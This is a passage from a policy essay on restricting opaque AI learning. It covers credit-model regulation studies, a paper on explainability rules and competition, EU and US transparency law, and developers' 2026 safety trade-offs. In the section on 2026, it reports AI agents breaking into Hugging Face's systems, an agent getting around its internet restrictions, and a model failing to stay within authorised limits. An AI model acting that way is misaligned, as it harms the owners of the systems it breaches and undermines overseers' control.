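| Trees, unregulated | 0.0934 | 4.55 points |
| Trees, summary chosen to describe the model in general | 0.1025 | 0.87 points |
| Trees, summary chosen to reveal group differences | 0.1031 | 0.04 points |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 0.1103 | 1.79 points |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 0.1142 | 1.00 point |

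With either summary, the regulated trees were more accurate and more equal than the simple models. In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Under normal economic conditions, the lender's simple model approved 63% of the people who later defaulted, compared with 53% for unregulated trees. The lender would bear those losses first and could pass them on to other borrowers by charging higher interest.

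In the second test, if errors are weighted as the lender weights them, 80% for normal times and 20% for a recession, the lender's error is 0.131 under the targeted summary, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with a simple model of its own choosing. A lender might therefore prefer a simple-models rule to the summary rule if it could choose the coefficients.

A five-variable regression is also a poor example of what transparent models can do. In Krishnamoorthy's tests on other data, the Explainable Boosting Machine did almost as well as the best boosted trees, so a rule that allowed such models would probably reduce accuracy far less. The theorem also depends on the regulator knowing what the disagreement is about. Safety researchers worry about networks that learn goals nobody intended, and a summary of a few variables could easily miss such a goal. By the inequality above,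 requiring simple models makes most sense in that case.

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models competition between firms rather than accuracy. In the model, two firms sell an AI-based product such as a loan. They decide first how to explain the AI's decisions, then how good to make the product, then what to charge. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which kind of explanation they prefer. A policy-maker seeking to maximise total welfare sets a level of explanation, which can be compulsory or optional.

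Competing firms can use explanations to set themselves apart. If two firms must both explain everything, they are left to compete mainly on quality and price, and may end up in a price war they can't sustain. In this analysis, compulsory full explanation can leave firms and customers alike worse off. Some compulsory explanation often improves welfare, but an optional standard can do as well, and so can an unregulated market under some conditions.

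The result is purely theoretical and has limited bearing on opaque learning. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations are free and don't reduce accuracy, because firms can add them to an existing black box. They leave out the cost of enforcement and any harm to people who aren't customers. A restriction on opaque learning would make the product itself more expensive or less accurate, and it would mainly be meant to protect people who aren't customers.

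### What current laws require

European law requires companies to explain significant automated decisions, but it doesn't require readable models. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of her credit score. The court held that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work that out by rerunning an opaque model with different inputs.

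The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Developers must make systems for these uses transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and must allow for human oversight. A neural network can meet these requirements. An amendment has postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* in July 2026.

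In the United States, lenders who refuse credit have to give specific reasons. Mohammadi and colleagues note that this has led credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce clearer reasons, so a rule about explanations can influence design without banning anything. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares results for different groups and doesn't require examining the model's internals. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, concerns the safety practices of the largest developers.

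These laws mostly regulate what a company must be able to say about a decision, or how it tests and documents a system. None of them limits opaque learning itself. Regulation can also burden some companies more than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some leading closed models for security risks but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. A restriction on opaque learning that also left out open models would penalise the companies that are easiest to supervise, and customers could switch to a model nobody had reviewed.

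### What developers gave up in 2026

No leading developer has restricted opaque learning, but several accepted other costs for safety in 2026. Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, taking precautions that depend on the size of its lead.

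OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider, open-ended pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

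By the delay formula, two weeks are equivalent to a compute multiple of about 1.1. The open-ended pause and the shelved model may have set OpenAI back much further. They show that a leading company will give up revenue when it sees a specific danger, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a compute multiple of 100 to avoid a danger it hasn't seen. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its customers and its legal position as well as the public.

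Developers seem more willing to accept a cost if their rivals share it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

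Outside evaluators could do harm by giving developers better information about their rivals, which makes a close race more dangerous in the race model. But that model doesn't let teams make binding agreements, and evaluators could help with those, because without inspection nobody could tell whether a developer was complying. A limit on opaque learning would need especially close inspection, because a product's behaviour may not reveal how much of the system people can understand.

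An agreement would also have to cover more than the current leaders. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted a compute multiple of 100, their new systems would perform like the best unrestricted ones from about 20 months earlier. Open-weight developers are only four to seven months behind today, so those who stayed outside the agreement would then lead by more than a year.
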